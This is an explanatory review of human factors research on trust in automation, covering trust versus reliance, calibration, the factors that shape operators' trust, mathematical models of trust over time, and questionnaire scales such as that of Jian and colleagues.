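# What trust in an autonomous system depends on, and how that dependence is measured

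## What trust and reliance are, and what they depend on

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns systems that sense, decide or act with little direction from a person, such as an autopilot, a car that parks itself or a program that writes software. Researchers ask why people let such a system act in some cases and take over in others. The system's record is only part of the answer, because different people treat the same system differently even when its record is the same.

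*A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives the example of a car that can parallel-park itself. MITRE says a teenager who grew up with tablets and smartphones is much more likely to have confidence in the car than a man in his sixties who still changes his own oil. It gives no data for this illustration, but a 1996 experiment by Riley found a similar difference. Pilots who were used to automation trusted it and relied on it more than students did, as Lee and See report in *Trust in automation* (2004).

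Researchers came to the question largely from two workplaces. In process plants that were moving to computer control, Zuboff (1988) met an operator who had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable away from both. Some operators in paper mills rejected the automated controllers. Laboratory work followed. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of methods, serious experiments on trust in automation began with Muir in the 1980s and Lee and Moray in 1991. Lee and Moray's participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that a pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another, while participants rated the plant's predictability and dependability, and their faith and trust in it.

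In the cockpit, the main worry was that pilots relied too much on automation. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, describes some four decades of experience in which pilots who supervised automation were slow to notice that something had gone wrong and slow to work out what it was. Even highly trained pilots did not fully understand every mode of their flight guidance systems.

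*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that early theories of trust in automation based trust mainly on the machine's technical performance, such as its reliability and predictability. Dekarske and colleagues note that many studies still treat performance as the only predictor of trust, and warn that this may underestimate how complex the interaction is.

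### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

An operator is the person who uses, supervises or can override a system. Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain. This closely follows the wording of Lee and See's definition, the usual one in the field, which adds that the person must be vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. Trust is relevant only when there is both uncertainty and risk.

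Other writers have defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to depend on someone, or as the act of depending itself. Lee and See distinguish these using a framework from social psychology, by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if nothing prevents it. In the parking example, the belief is that the car rarely touches the kerb, and the attitude is the driver's ease at leaving the job to it. The intention is the decision to use the function tonight, and the behaviour is pressing the button and letting go of the wheel. Trust is the attitude in this framework. A researcher who instead defines trust as behaviour will mistake other influences on behaviour for trust, such as a heavy workload or a driver's doubts about his own parking.

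Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what a system does or advises, or leaving it to act unchecked. Lee and See treat it as switching the automation on or off, but acknowledge that this is a simplification, since many systems have several modes and people may hand over only part of a task. In research on alarms, reliance means only not acting while the alarm is silent, and acting when it sounds is called compliance. A nurse who runs to every alarm but also keeps checking the patient between alarms is high on compliance and low on reliance in this narrower sense.

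### Trustworthiness and calibration

A system's trustworthiness is how well it can actually do its assigned task under the conditions in which it works. Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds trustworthiness, and distrust when trust falls short of it.

Trust can match a system's average capability without matching its capability in particular conditions. Suppose the car parks successfully in 98 of 100 attempts in dry, marked bays and in 72 of 100 in snow, and its owner meets both conditions equally often. An owner who expects 85 successes in 100 everywhere is right on average, but too wary in the dry and too confident in snow. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust follows a particular function or moment, and "resolution" for how much trust changes when capability changes.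 An owner whose expectation falls only from 90 to 85 in snow has poor resolution.

Overreliance is relying on a system when one should not, and underreliance is failing to rely on it when one should. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" and "disuse" to mean much the same things, and both words are still common. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly lead to disuse.

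A bad outcome does not by itself prove overreliance. If a system is right nine times in ten, the operator alone is right seven times in ten, and the operator cannot tell when the system is wrong, relying on the system is the better policy even though it will fail one time in ten. Whether a decision was overreliance depends on what the operator could have known and what the alternative was. Failing to intervene also does not prove that an operator trusted the system. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* clearly relied on their navigation system, and they probably trusted it, but their trust is an inference.

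### Relying without trust, and trusting without use

Suppose the man in his sixties has hurt his neck and cannot turn to look behind him. He still expects the car to scrape the kerb, but he uses the parking function because he would scrape it worse himself. He is relying on a system he distrusts. The teenager comes to an empty street and a space twice the length of the car. She fully trusts the parking function, but starting it takes longer than parking by hand, so she parks the car herself.

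Lee and See note that in real work, operators who trust automation and intend to use it may still not do so, because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators' confidence in themselves also affects their choice. In Lee and Moray's 1994 experiments, operators with high self-confidence and little trust in the automatic controller tended towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence were more inclined to use the controller. Whether an operator uses automation therefore depends on how it compares with the alternative, and not on trust alone.

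People's stated attitudes can even contradict their behavior. Dzindolet and her colleagues found in 2002 that people were more likely to leave an automated aid unused than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid. Logs of button presses measure reliance, while questionnaires measure reported trust, and the two are often weakly related.

### Four kinds of influence

Trust and reliance depend on four groups of factors. The first is the system itself: how reliable and predictable it is, and how well the operator can understand what it is doing and why.

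Circumstances are the conditions of the task when the operator decides how much to rely on the system, such as the risk, the operator's workload, the time pressure and any recent errors. According to the U.S. Air Force document, airmen will hand over more to a system when a mistake could do less harm, when they can check its performance as it happens, or when doing the job themselves would put them under hostile fire. Because circumstances change, an airman may make a different decision about the same system an hour later.

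The environment is the lasting setting of the work, including weather and terrain, other people, workplace rules, and default settings. It can affect the machine as well as the person. Bad weather can make an automated system less capable, so that relying on it becomes a mistake even if it was sensible the day before. Colleagues can affect how the operator responds to the system. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and others, people generally grew slower to respond to warnings as false alarms occurred, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect, even though the alarm itself had not improved.

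Operator background includes training, task skill, experience with automation, age, culture and a general readiness to trust machines. Zuboff found that plant operators who had already worked with computer systems trusted and accepted automation more. Lee and See suggest how a small difference in background might grow into a large difference in trust. An operator who is slightly more willing to trust the automation switches it on, watches it work and trusts it more. A slightly warier colleague stays with manual control and learns little about what the machine can do, so his trust doesn't grow. This would explain why two people can disagree for years about the same unchanged machine, and Lee and See offer it as a possible explanation for the wide differences between individuals in experiments.

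The four groups of factors interact. Kantowitz and colleagues tested a navigation aid for drivers in 1997 and found that its errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. Parasuraman and Riley judged the use of automation difficult to predict because of such interactions and the large differences between individuals.

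### MITRE's framework, and where others draw the lines

Many authors sort the factors that trust depends on into three groups, which in MITRE's framework are people, the machine and the environment. The framework, which Lacher, Grabowski and Cook first presented at a symposium in 2014, is a scheme for discussion and does not estimate how much each factor matters. Its most useful part is the distinction between competency and confidence. Competency is what the machine can actually do. It is an engineering trait that depends on the hardware, the algorithms and the quality of the development work, and it exists whether or not anyone can measure it. Confidence is a human trait that people form from the evidence they observe, the evidence others present to them, and their own experience and culture, so test results account for only part of it. Operators also want the machine to do the right thing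 for the right reasons, and a list of passed tests may not show whether it does.

The teenager and the older man differ in confidence even though the machine's competency is the same for both. A software update can also change a machine's competency overnight without changing its users' confidence.

MITRE then describes a machine's trustworthiness as its competency given how much authority it has and what its actions could lead to. A system can therefore deserve trust to suggest a parking space but not to drive into it. MITRE advises extending authority as evidence accumulates, following the rule for twin-engined airliners, which lets airlines fly routes further from a diversion airport as confidence in an engine's reliability grows. It concludes that trust should not exceed trustworthiness. This guards against overreliance, but trust should not fall short of trustworthiness either, as Lee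 and See argue, because too little trust also does harm.

MITRE treats circumstances as part of the environment, where "environmental circumstances" set the context for both the people and the machine. The U.S. Air Force document lists system, individual and situational factors, and its situational factors (time constraints, workload, effort, competing tasks) are all circumstances. It classes a recent failure as a system factor, although it could equally be part of the state of the task. Li and colleagues distinguish the trustor, the trustee and their interactive context. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish human, robot and environmental factors.

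None of these divisions is wrong, but they affect how one reads results. A finding about "the environment" may concern snow, office rules or a brief period of heavy workload. It helps to treat workload separately because it can change within a single task, while rules and terrain mostly stay the same. A manager who wants to change how people rely on a machine would also have to address each one differently.

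### How researchers express the strength of an influence

Researchers need a common scale to compare the strength of different influences. They call this strength the effect size, and this field usually uses two kinds.

The correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1, when they fit a falling line exactly, through 0, when they have no straight-line relationship, to 1, when they fit a rising line exactly. Suppose five drivers have used a parking system for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years and rate their trust in it at 2, 4, 3, 5 and 4 out of 5. Trust tends to rise with experience, and *r* is about 0.69. Squaring *r* gives 0.48, so a straight line fitted to the five points accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings.

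The other measure, *d*, describes the gap between two groups in units of the ordinary spread within them:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual ratings typically lie from their group's average. If drivers who saw the system park flawlessly rate their trust at 7.2 out of 10 on average, drivers who saw it hit a kerb average 6.0, and the standard deviation in each group is 1.5, then *d* is 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8. If the ratings follow a bell curve, roughly 79 per cent of the drivers who saw flawless parking trust the system more than the average driver in the other group.

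The two measures usually come from different kinds of study. The meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which statistically pooled earlier results, contained 69 correlational effect sizes and 47 experimental ones. A correlation from a survey does not establish the direction of cause, because experience may have taught the five drivers to trust the system, or the more trusting drivers may have bought it earlier. When an experimenter randomly assigns which drivers see the kerb hit, a difference too large to attribute to chance can be attributed to what they saw. The same *d* between young and old drivers does not justify that kind of conclusion about age, because nobody can randomly assign age.

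Either number also depends on the range a study covered. A study that compares a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time with one that is right half the time will probably find a larger effect of reliability than a study that compares 95 per cent with 90, even if the machines and people are otherwise alike.

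## Why good performance alone does not settle trust

Two operators who know a machine's success rate can still be right to treat the machine differently, because the decision to hand over a job also depends on how often the operator would succeed alone, how much work the machine would save and how serious a mistake would be. Operators also seldom know the success rate, so they have to judge the machine from what they have seen and heard of it.

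### When relying is sensible

Suppose a machine gets a job right with probability *p*, and an operator working alone gets it right with probability *q*. A mistake costs *L*, whoever makes it. Doing the job by hand takes extra effort, which costs *k*. The average costs are:

cost of relying = (1 − *p*)*L*

cost of working by hand = (1 − *q*)*L* + *k*

Relying is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second. Dividing both by *L* and rearranging gives the rule:

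*p* > *q* − *k*/*L*

A machine can be slightly worse than the operator and still be worth using, because it saves effort. How much worse it can be depends on the ratio *k*/*L*, where *k* is the effort of doing one job by hand and *L* is the harm from a mistake. Suppose the ratio is 0.05, so that a mistake is 20 times as bad as doing one job by hand, and that the machine works in both clear weather and fog.

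| | Machine is right | Skilled operator alone | Skilled operator should rely if machine exceeds | Novice alone | Novice should rely if machine exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% | 90% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Fog | 75% | 85% | 80% | 60% | 55% |

The novice should rely on the machine in both clear weather and fog, while the skilled operator should rely on it in clear weather but take over in fog.

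If 80 per cent of jobs come in clear weather, the machine is right 91 per cent of the time overall and the skilled operator 89 per cent. Anyone who compared only these averages would leave the machine running in fog, which results in nine mistakes per 100 jobs. If the skilled operator takes over for the 20 foggy jobs, the total falls to seven. The extra effort counts as one more mistake, so taking over is still better by the equivalent of one mistake. If a novice did the same, the total would rise to 12, and the novice would have the extra work as well.

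Both *k* and *L* can change while the machine stays the same. A heavy workload makes manual work more of a burden, which raises *k* and favours using the machine. If a mistake does ten times as much harm, *k*/*L* falls to 0.005, and the operator should rely only on a machine that is almost as good as they are. When a machine takes more effort to set up than the job itself, *k* is negative and the machine has to be better than the operator, which is why the teenager on the empty street parked the car herself.

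The rule simplifies the choice by treating every mistake as equally serious and every job as separate. An operator may sensibly hand over a job that the machine will probably do worse than they would, to learn how it behaves. The rule also leaves out the option of relying on the machine and checking it occasionally. Moray argued in 2003 that a monitor who misses some failures may still be monitoring optimally, if the effort of checking more often outweighs the chance of finding something wrong.

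### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Operators cannot observe *p* or *q* directly. Lee and Moray hypothesize that operators compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, and tend to work by hand when their self-confidence is greater. Trust then takes the place of *p* in the rule and self-confidence takes the place of *q*, although neither is strictly a probability. This comparison requires trust and self-confidence to be separate attitudes, and Lee and Moray found in their 1994 analysis that trust in a particular controller was independent of self-confidence.

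Self-confidence can be mistaken. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Here *p* equals *q* by design, so under the rule, people should rely on the machine whenever it saves any effort. The students in Riley's experiment, who relied on automation less than the pilots did, also had more confidence in themselves. Lee and See report that this result was put down to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation, but pilots and students differ in other ways too.

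Subtracting self-confidence from trust also discards information. The difference is zero both for a driver who rates each at 0.9 out of 1 and for a driver who rates each at 0.3. In a 1999 study by Lee, Gore and Campbell, drivers who had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves could not comfortably rely on either, and their workload rose. A model that keeps only the difference cannot distinguish these drivers from drivers who trust both the system and themselves.

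Responsibility may matter as well. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let some participants delegate a task to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another person, although the same controller did the work in both cases. People who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed person. This belief did not have the same effect on delegation to the automation, where trust in the automation was a better predictor of the decision. One explanation is that operators share responsibility with a human partner but feel solely responsible for what a machine does. If so, the same mistake is worse for them when a machine makes it, and *L* depends on the partner as well as on the damage.

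### What operators base their trust on

Muir started from theories of trust between people. She took from the sociologist Barber the idea that trust combines three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that the other party is technically competent, and that it will carry out its duties responsibly. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships, gave her the idea that trust develops in stages. It rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith that the other party will cope with whatever happens.

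*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes two equations that Muir wrote for the three expectations. The first adds them together, so great competence can make up for complete irresponsibility. The second gives each expectation its own weight and also multiplies them with one another, so competence can count for less when the operator thinks the trusted party is irresponsible. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues think the second kind of equation may be more accurate, but they note that it is hard to say how to measure predictability, dependability and faith.

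If trust develops in these stages, predictability should be the best guide to an operator's overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then faith. Muir and Moray tested this in 1996 and found the opposite order, with faith first, then dependability, then predictability. The abstract of their paper, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, nevertheless concludes that models of trust between people capture some important aspects of trust in machines. It also reports that operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they perceived the automation to be. That result gives performance a large role, but perceived competence can differ from the machine's actual record.

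In the process plants Zuboff observed, by contrast, workers moved from trial and error to understanding the technology and then to faith, much as Muir expected. Lee and See reconcile the two findings by replacing the stages with three kinds of information, any of which can come first. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. Muir and Moray's participants had read a description of what the automation was for, so they could trust its purpose before they saw it operate.

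This explanation is plausible, but it could explain either order after the fact. A stricter test would give one group a written account of the machine's purpose, let another group only watch it run, and compare how trust developed in each.

The three kinds of information better explain why two machines with equally bad records can earn different levels of trust. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. People also relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A controller that always runs five degrees too hot performs badly, but an operator who knows about the error still understands the process and can correct for it.

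Operators also seem to distinguish the three when they rate a machine. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, participants rated their trust on a scale for each. Changes in how well the system performed affected the performance ratings most, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

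Lee and See also propose that trust with several bases is more robust than trust with only one, which would explain why trust in automation sometimes survives failures and sometimes collapses. Their evidence comes mainly from relationships between people. Purpose is the hardest basis to apply to machines, because in people it involves loyalty and goodwill, which machines lack. Lee and See answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions.

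Lee and See distinguish three ways in which people turn such information into trust. In the analytic way, people estimate probabilities and consequences, much as the rule above does. In the analogical way, they rely on categories, as when they trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. In the affective way, trust is partly a feeling, which changes when someone or something confirms or violates a person's expectations. Lee and See believe that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. If they are right, the rule shows what operators ought to do but poorly describes how they decide. However, much of their evidence about feeling comes from gambling tasks and from patients with damage to the front of the brain, not from people using automation.

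### Trust before, during and after use

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's paper and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust comes from a person's personality, beliefs and background, and exists before they encounter a particular system. Situational trust depends on current conditions, either external, such as weather that makes the task harder, or internal, such as the operator's mood or mental load. Learned trust comes from experience with the system.

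Under their scheme, disposition should matter most at the start, when the operator has little else to go on. Lee and See cite supporting work on relationships between people, in which a general tendency to trust has most influence in ambiguous situations and less as the relationship progresses. For learned trust, Madhavan and colleagues found that operators judge automation more harshly when it fails on an easy task than on a difficult one. Even when the number of errors is the same, an operator may reasonably conclude more from a mistake they would never have made themselves.

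Surprisingly, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation sometimes detect more of its failures than less trusting people do. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) measured this tendency with a questionnaire on complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people with low scores. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

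According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, situational trust changes over seconds or minutes, learned trust over hours or days, and dispositional trust over years or decades. An hour-long experiment can therefore track changes in situational trust and some changes in learned trust, but it can only record the dispositional trust a participant arrives with. The researchers criticise one model for including the strength of a person's prior beliefs when the data came from trials only seconds or minutes apart.

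The same reviewers point out that Hoff and Bashir give no clear way to quantify each component and do not specify how the components combine. Hoff and Bashir's scheme helps researchers decide what to record, but almost any result would be consistent with it. Mathematical models make more specific predictions, so they can be shown to be wrong.

### Models of trust over time

The earliest of these models that is still in common use is Lee and Moray's time-series model. It calculates trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial and from what the machine has just done:

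*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁[*P*(*t*) + φ₂*P*(*t* − 1)] + *A*₂[*F*(*t*) + φ₃*F*(*t* − 1)] + *a*(*t*)

Here *T* is trust, *P* is how well the system performed, *F* records a fault, and *a* is random variation. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The other constants set how much carries over from the previous trial. If φ₁ is 0.7 and the other carried-over terms are set to zero, a fault that takes 2 points off a ten-point rating still lowers it by 1.4 points one trial later, 0.98 after two trials and 0.69 after three. Trust may therefore still be recovering after the machine is working perfectly again.

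Lee and See report that a time-series equation of this type accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. The fit is close, but fitting an equation to behaviour is easier than predicting how someone new will behave. The model is also linear, so a fault lowers trust by the same amount in an experienced operator as in a beginner, and the equation can predict trust values outside the rating scale.

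Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, describes how a preference between two options builds up and wavers while a person decides. Gao and Lee adapted it to automation in 2006. In their version trust moves part of the way, at each step, towards what the operator currently believes the machine can do:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*T*(*n* − 1) + *sB*(*n*) + random variation

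*B* is the belief and *s*, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adjustment. Self-confidence follows an equation of the same form, based on the operator's belief about their own ability. Preference for the automation is trust minus self-confidence, which expresses Lee and Moray's hypothesis as a formula.

When trust adjusts slowly, the skilled operator in the fog can rely on the machine for too long. Suppose that after a long clear spell this operator's trust is 0.95. When fog comes down, the operator learns immediately that the machine is now right only 75 per cent of the time. Self-confidence is already 0.85, so the operator should take over once trust is below 0.80. If *s* is 0.2 and random variation is left out, trust is 0.91 after one foggy job and 0.85 after three, and falls below 0.80 only after the seventh. The operator therefore relies on the machine for seven jobs too many, despite knowing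 its accuracy from the start of the fog.

According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, Gao and Lee's model reproduces this inertia and the non-linear relation between trust, self-confidence and reliance seen in earlier experiments. Gao and Lee acknowledged that the model needed testing against a wider range of data.

Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*, built a similar equation into a computer aid for assigning tasks, with search and rescue as their example. The simulated operator relies on the aid when preference reaches a threshold. They added a bias towards agreement, so the operator's belief in the aid rises when it suggests what the operator had already chosen. When the model indicates that the operator is not relying on the aid, the aid suggests the operator's likely choice. It gives its own best suggestion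 only when the model indicates that the operator is relying on it. Reliance can then grow without any improvement in the aid's ability.

This approach improved results in simulation. The task choices came from 926 people who had chosen between gambles, and a neural network predicted their next choice correctly about 83 per cent of the time on validation data. But none of these people had relied on the aid or rejected it. The equation simulated their reliance, so the study shows what would happen if people behaved as the equation assumes.

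The beta model is simpler. It keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences with the machine and *b* for bad ones, and calculates trust as:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The name comes from the beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose average is this fraction. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting totals represent what the operator believed beforehand. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) lets both the starting totals and the amounts added differ from person to person.

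Suppose each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 3 to *b*, and two operators watch the same machine succeed nine times and fail once. The first operator starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, a trust of 0.80. The second starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, a trust of 0.50. After the ten jobs, the first has *a* = 17 and *b* = 5, a trust of 0.77, and the second has *a* = 11 and *b* = 5, a trust of 0.69. After seeing the same record, the first operator trusts the machine slightly less and the second trusts it much more, and they still disagree.

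If the machine keeps succeeding nine times in ten, both operators' trust will eventually settle at 0.75. The effect of their starting beliefs fades in this model, but failures continue to count for more than successes, so both operators will underestimate the machine however long they use it. Each new result also changes their trust less as the number of jobs grows. A failure on the first job would have reduced the first operator's trust from 0.80 to 0.62. After 100 jobs, 90 of them successful, one more failure reduces it by less than 0.02.

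The beta model only adds up successes and failures, so it would give the same final trust to a machine that improved and a machine that declined if their totals matched. Experiments suggest that the order should matter. Lee and See cite work by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) in which trust and reliance stayed lower for automation that began with low reliability and then improved.

The totals also don't show where the failures occurred. A single pair of totals would combine the foggy jobs with the clear ones and hide the difference that matters to the skilled operator. Itoh and Tanaka's model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also review, avoids this by assigning trust separately to each operating condition. Trust is complete where the operator considers the machine dependable and zero where they consider it undependable. The overall rating is the average across conditions, so a rating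 of 0.8 could come from someone who trusts the machine completely in four conditions out of five and not at all in the fifth.

Operators also learn from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the beta model to teams, where a person can update their trust in a robot by comparing it with the trust a colleague reports. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, but the misleading gossip in the experiment by Bliss and others would violate that assumption.

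### How well the models predict

Guo and Yang tested their model on trust ratings from 39 participants. Each had completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones whose threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and had rated their trust after every trial. For each participant, Guo and Yang set the model's starting assumptions using only the other 38 participants' data. The model then used the participant's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that to predict the rest.

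Guo and Yang's model had a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for the time-series model and 0.139 for Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo. The comparison was somewhat unequal because OPTIMo can also infer trust from the moments when a person steps in to correct a robot. Guo and Yang removed this feature so that all three models used only the machine's performance. They also did not compare their model with simply repeating a participant's latest rating, which could be hard to beat once trust has stabilised.

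The model's accuracy depended on continuing to ask people about their trust. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. The model also fit some people better than others. Guo and Yang found three groups: people whose trust followed the machine's performance and then stabilised, "oscillators" whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low. Four participants reported very little trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did.

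These were predictions of what people said about their trust, which can differ from how they act. OPTIMo addresses behaviour more directly because it relates trust to interventions, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that it accurately predicted people's trust-related behaviour in a simulated laboratory experiment. Neither the model nor that experiment included risk, although whether it is sensible to rely on a system depends partly on how serious an error would be.

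Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose a measure of trust that uses reliance directly. The part covering hours and days multiplies the share of time the automation is on by the automation's relative risk and by a score that rises as the automation performs worse. Someone who keeps using a poor and risky machine is therefore rated as trusting it highly. This may be correct for some operators, but an overloaded operator with no better option would get the same rating.

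Applying a model to a new task is harder still. The time-series model requires someone to redefine performance and faults for each system, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues consider it closely tied to the experiment it came from. They think decision field theory, OPTIMo and the beta model could apply to other tasks, but having suitable inputs does not show that the predictions would be accurate. Guo and Yang's participants all did the same task with drones of constant reliability and learned the result of every trial immediately. Their test therefore cannot show whether a person who weighs failures three times as heavily as successes with a drone would do the same with an autopilot, or with a machine that improves after a software update.

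## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. A trust questionnaire, or scale, is a list of statements (items) that people rate, often from 1 to 7. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, counted 30 such scales as well as many single questions, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025). The review warns that newcomers tend to write their own items without testing them. Two experiments that both report a change in "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

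### How researchers build and check a scale

A single question such as "How much do you trust this system?" takes a few seconds to answer, but a respondent who misreads it can give a misleading answer. With several items on the same attitude, accidental errors partly cancel out. The researcher writes the items, collects ratings and runs a factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group suggests an underlying quantity, called a factor, and an item's loading measures how closely it follows that factor. If drivers who call a parking system reliable also call it dependable, those two items probably share a factor, while an item about how easy the buttons are to find probably belongs to another.

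The next check is reliability, which here means the consistency of the measurement and not of the machine. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items on a common scale whose average correlation with each other is *r*, it is:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A long scale can have a high Cronbach's alpha even when its items are only loosely related. If the average correlation between items is 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) recommends an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. It also recommends keeping alpha below 0.95, because a higher value suggests that several items repeat the same question.

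Alpha is based on the assumption that all the items belong to one factor, but a high value does not confirm this. Alpha would still be 0.92 for a scale with five items of one kind and seven of another, with correlations of 0.7 within each kind and 0.3 between them. Razin and Feigh prefer McDonald's omega, a related statistic that requires fewer assumptions, but trust researchers rarely use it.

Validity is whether the scale measures trust. Answers to twelve questions about how pleasant a car's voice is could correlate almost perfectly with one another and still reveal little about trust. Researchers check validity by testing whether scores fall when the machine gets worse, whether they correlate with related attitudes, and whether they help predict what people intend to do or actually do.

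### The scale of Jian and colleagues

The most widely used trust scale comes from a 1998 U.S. Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, which became a journal article in 2000. Jian and colleagues wanted to start from the words that people connect with trust, whereas earlier researchers had derived their questionnaire items from theories of trust.

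Jian and colleagues reduced a large collection of words to 96 with the help of seven graduate students of English or linguistics. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, some with respect to people, some to automated systems and some to trust in general. Jian and colleagues kept 30 words and asked 30 new participants to rate the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. A cluster analysis, which groups words that people judge to be alike, produced twelve clusters for automated systems, and Jian and colleagues wrote one questionnaire item for each.

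| Item | Words in the cluster | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat | reversed |
| I am wary of the system | beware | reversed |
| The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | cruel, harm | reversed |
| I am confident in the system | assurance, confidence | as marked |
| The system is reliable | honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | as marked |
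| I am familiar with the system | familiarity | as marked |

People rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the five distrust items, so that a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and then average all twelve ratings.

The method has a weak point where it turns words into statements. Participants had judged "friendship" and "love" to be close to "reliability", but "The system is reliable" conveys little of either. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales object that Jian and colleagues tested words while the finished scale consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Only ten people supplied the similarity ratings for automated systems, and they had no particular system in mind. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested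 validating it by making a system worse and checking that people's ratings and their use of the system both fell.

Researchers adopted the scale widely before they had done much of this work. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale's original form skews answers towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint of 4 is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two versions of a system is safer if both groups fill in the same form, because the skew should affect both scores.

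### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues also used the word ratings to test whether trust and distrust are opposites. They compared each word's average trust rating with its average distrust rating, which came from a different group of participants. For automated systems, the correlation across the 96 words was −0.95. They concluded that trust and distrust lie on one dimension and that a single scale can measure both.

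This correlation is evidence about what words mean: people who connect "honesty" with trust do not connect it with distrust. But a person can still be both confident in a particular machine and suspicious of it. Suppose one driver marks 4 for all twelve items about her parking system, and another marks 6 for all twelve. After reversal, their averages are close, at 4.0 and 4.3, even though the first driver has no strong opinion and the second may think that the system parks very well and also that she must watch it every second.

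Later studies gave people the actual statements and generally found two factors. Spain and colleagues found them in 2008, as did Perrig and colleagues in 2023 for an AI that estimated property values. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) points out that this AI always behaved in a trustworthy way, so participants had little reason to distrust it. The same preprint describes a validation study with chatbots and automated vehicles in which some participants saw a system that worked well and others saw one that failed. The published account, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), reports that the results did not support a single factor and that separate factors for trust and distrust fitted them better.

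McGrath and colleagues also found two factors. The item about being wary of the system loaded on both in their first study, at 0.40 and 0.48, but fitted better with the distrust items in their second. Wariness may be ambiguous, since a careful operator can be wary of a machine they trust. In the second study, they compared two ways of dividing the items between two factors but did not report a one-factor model.

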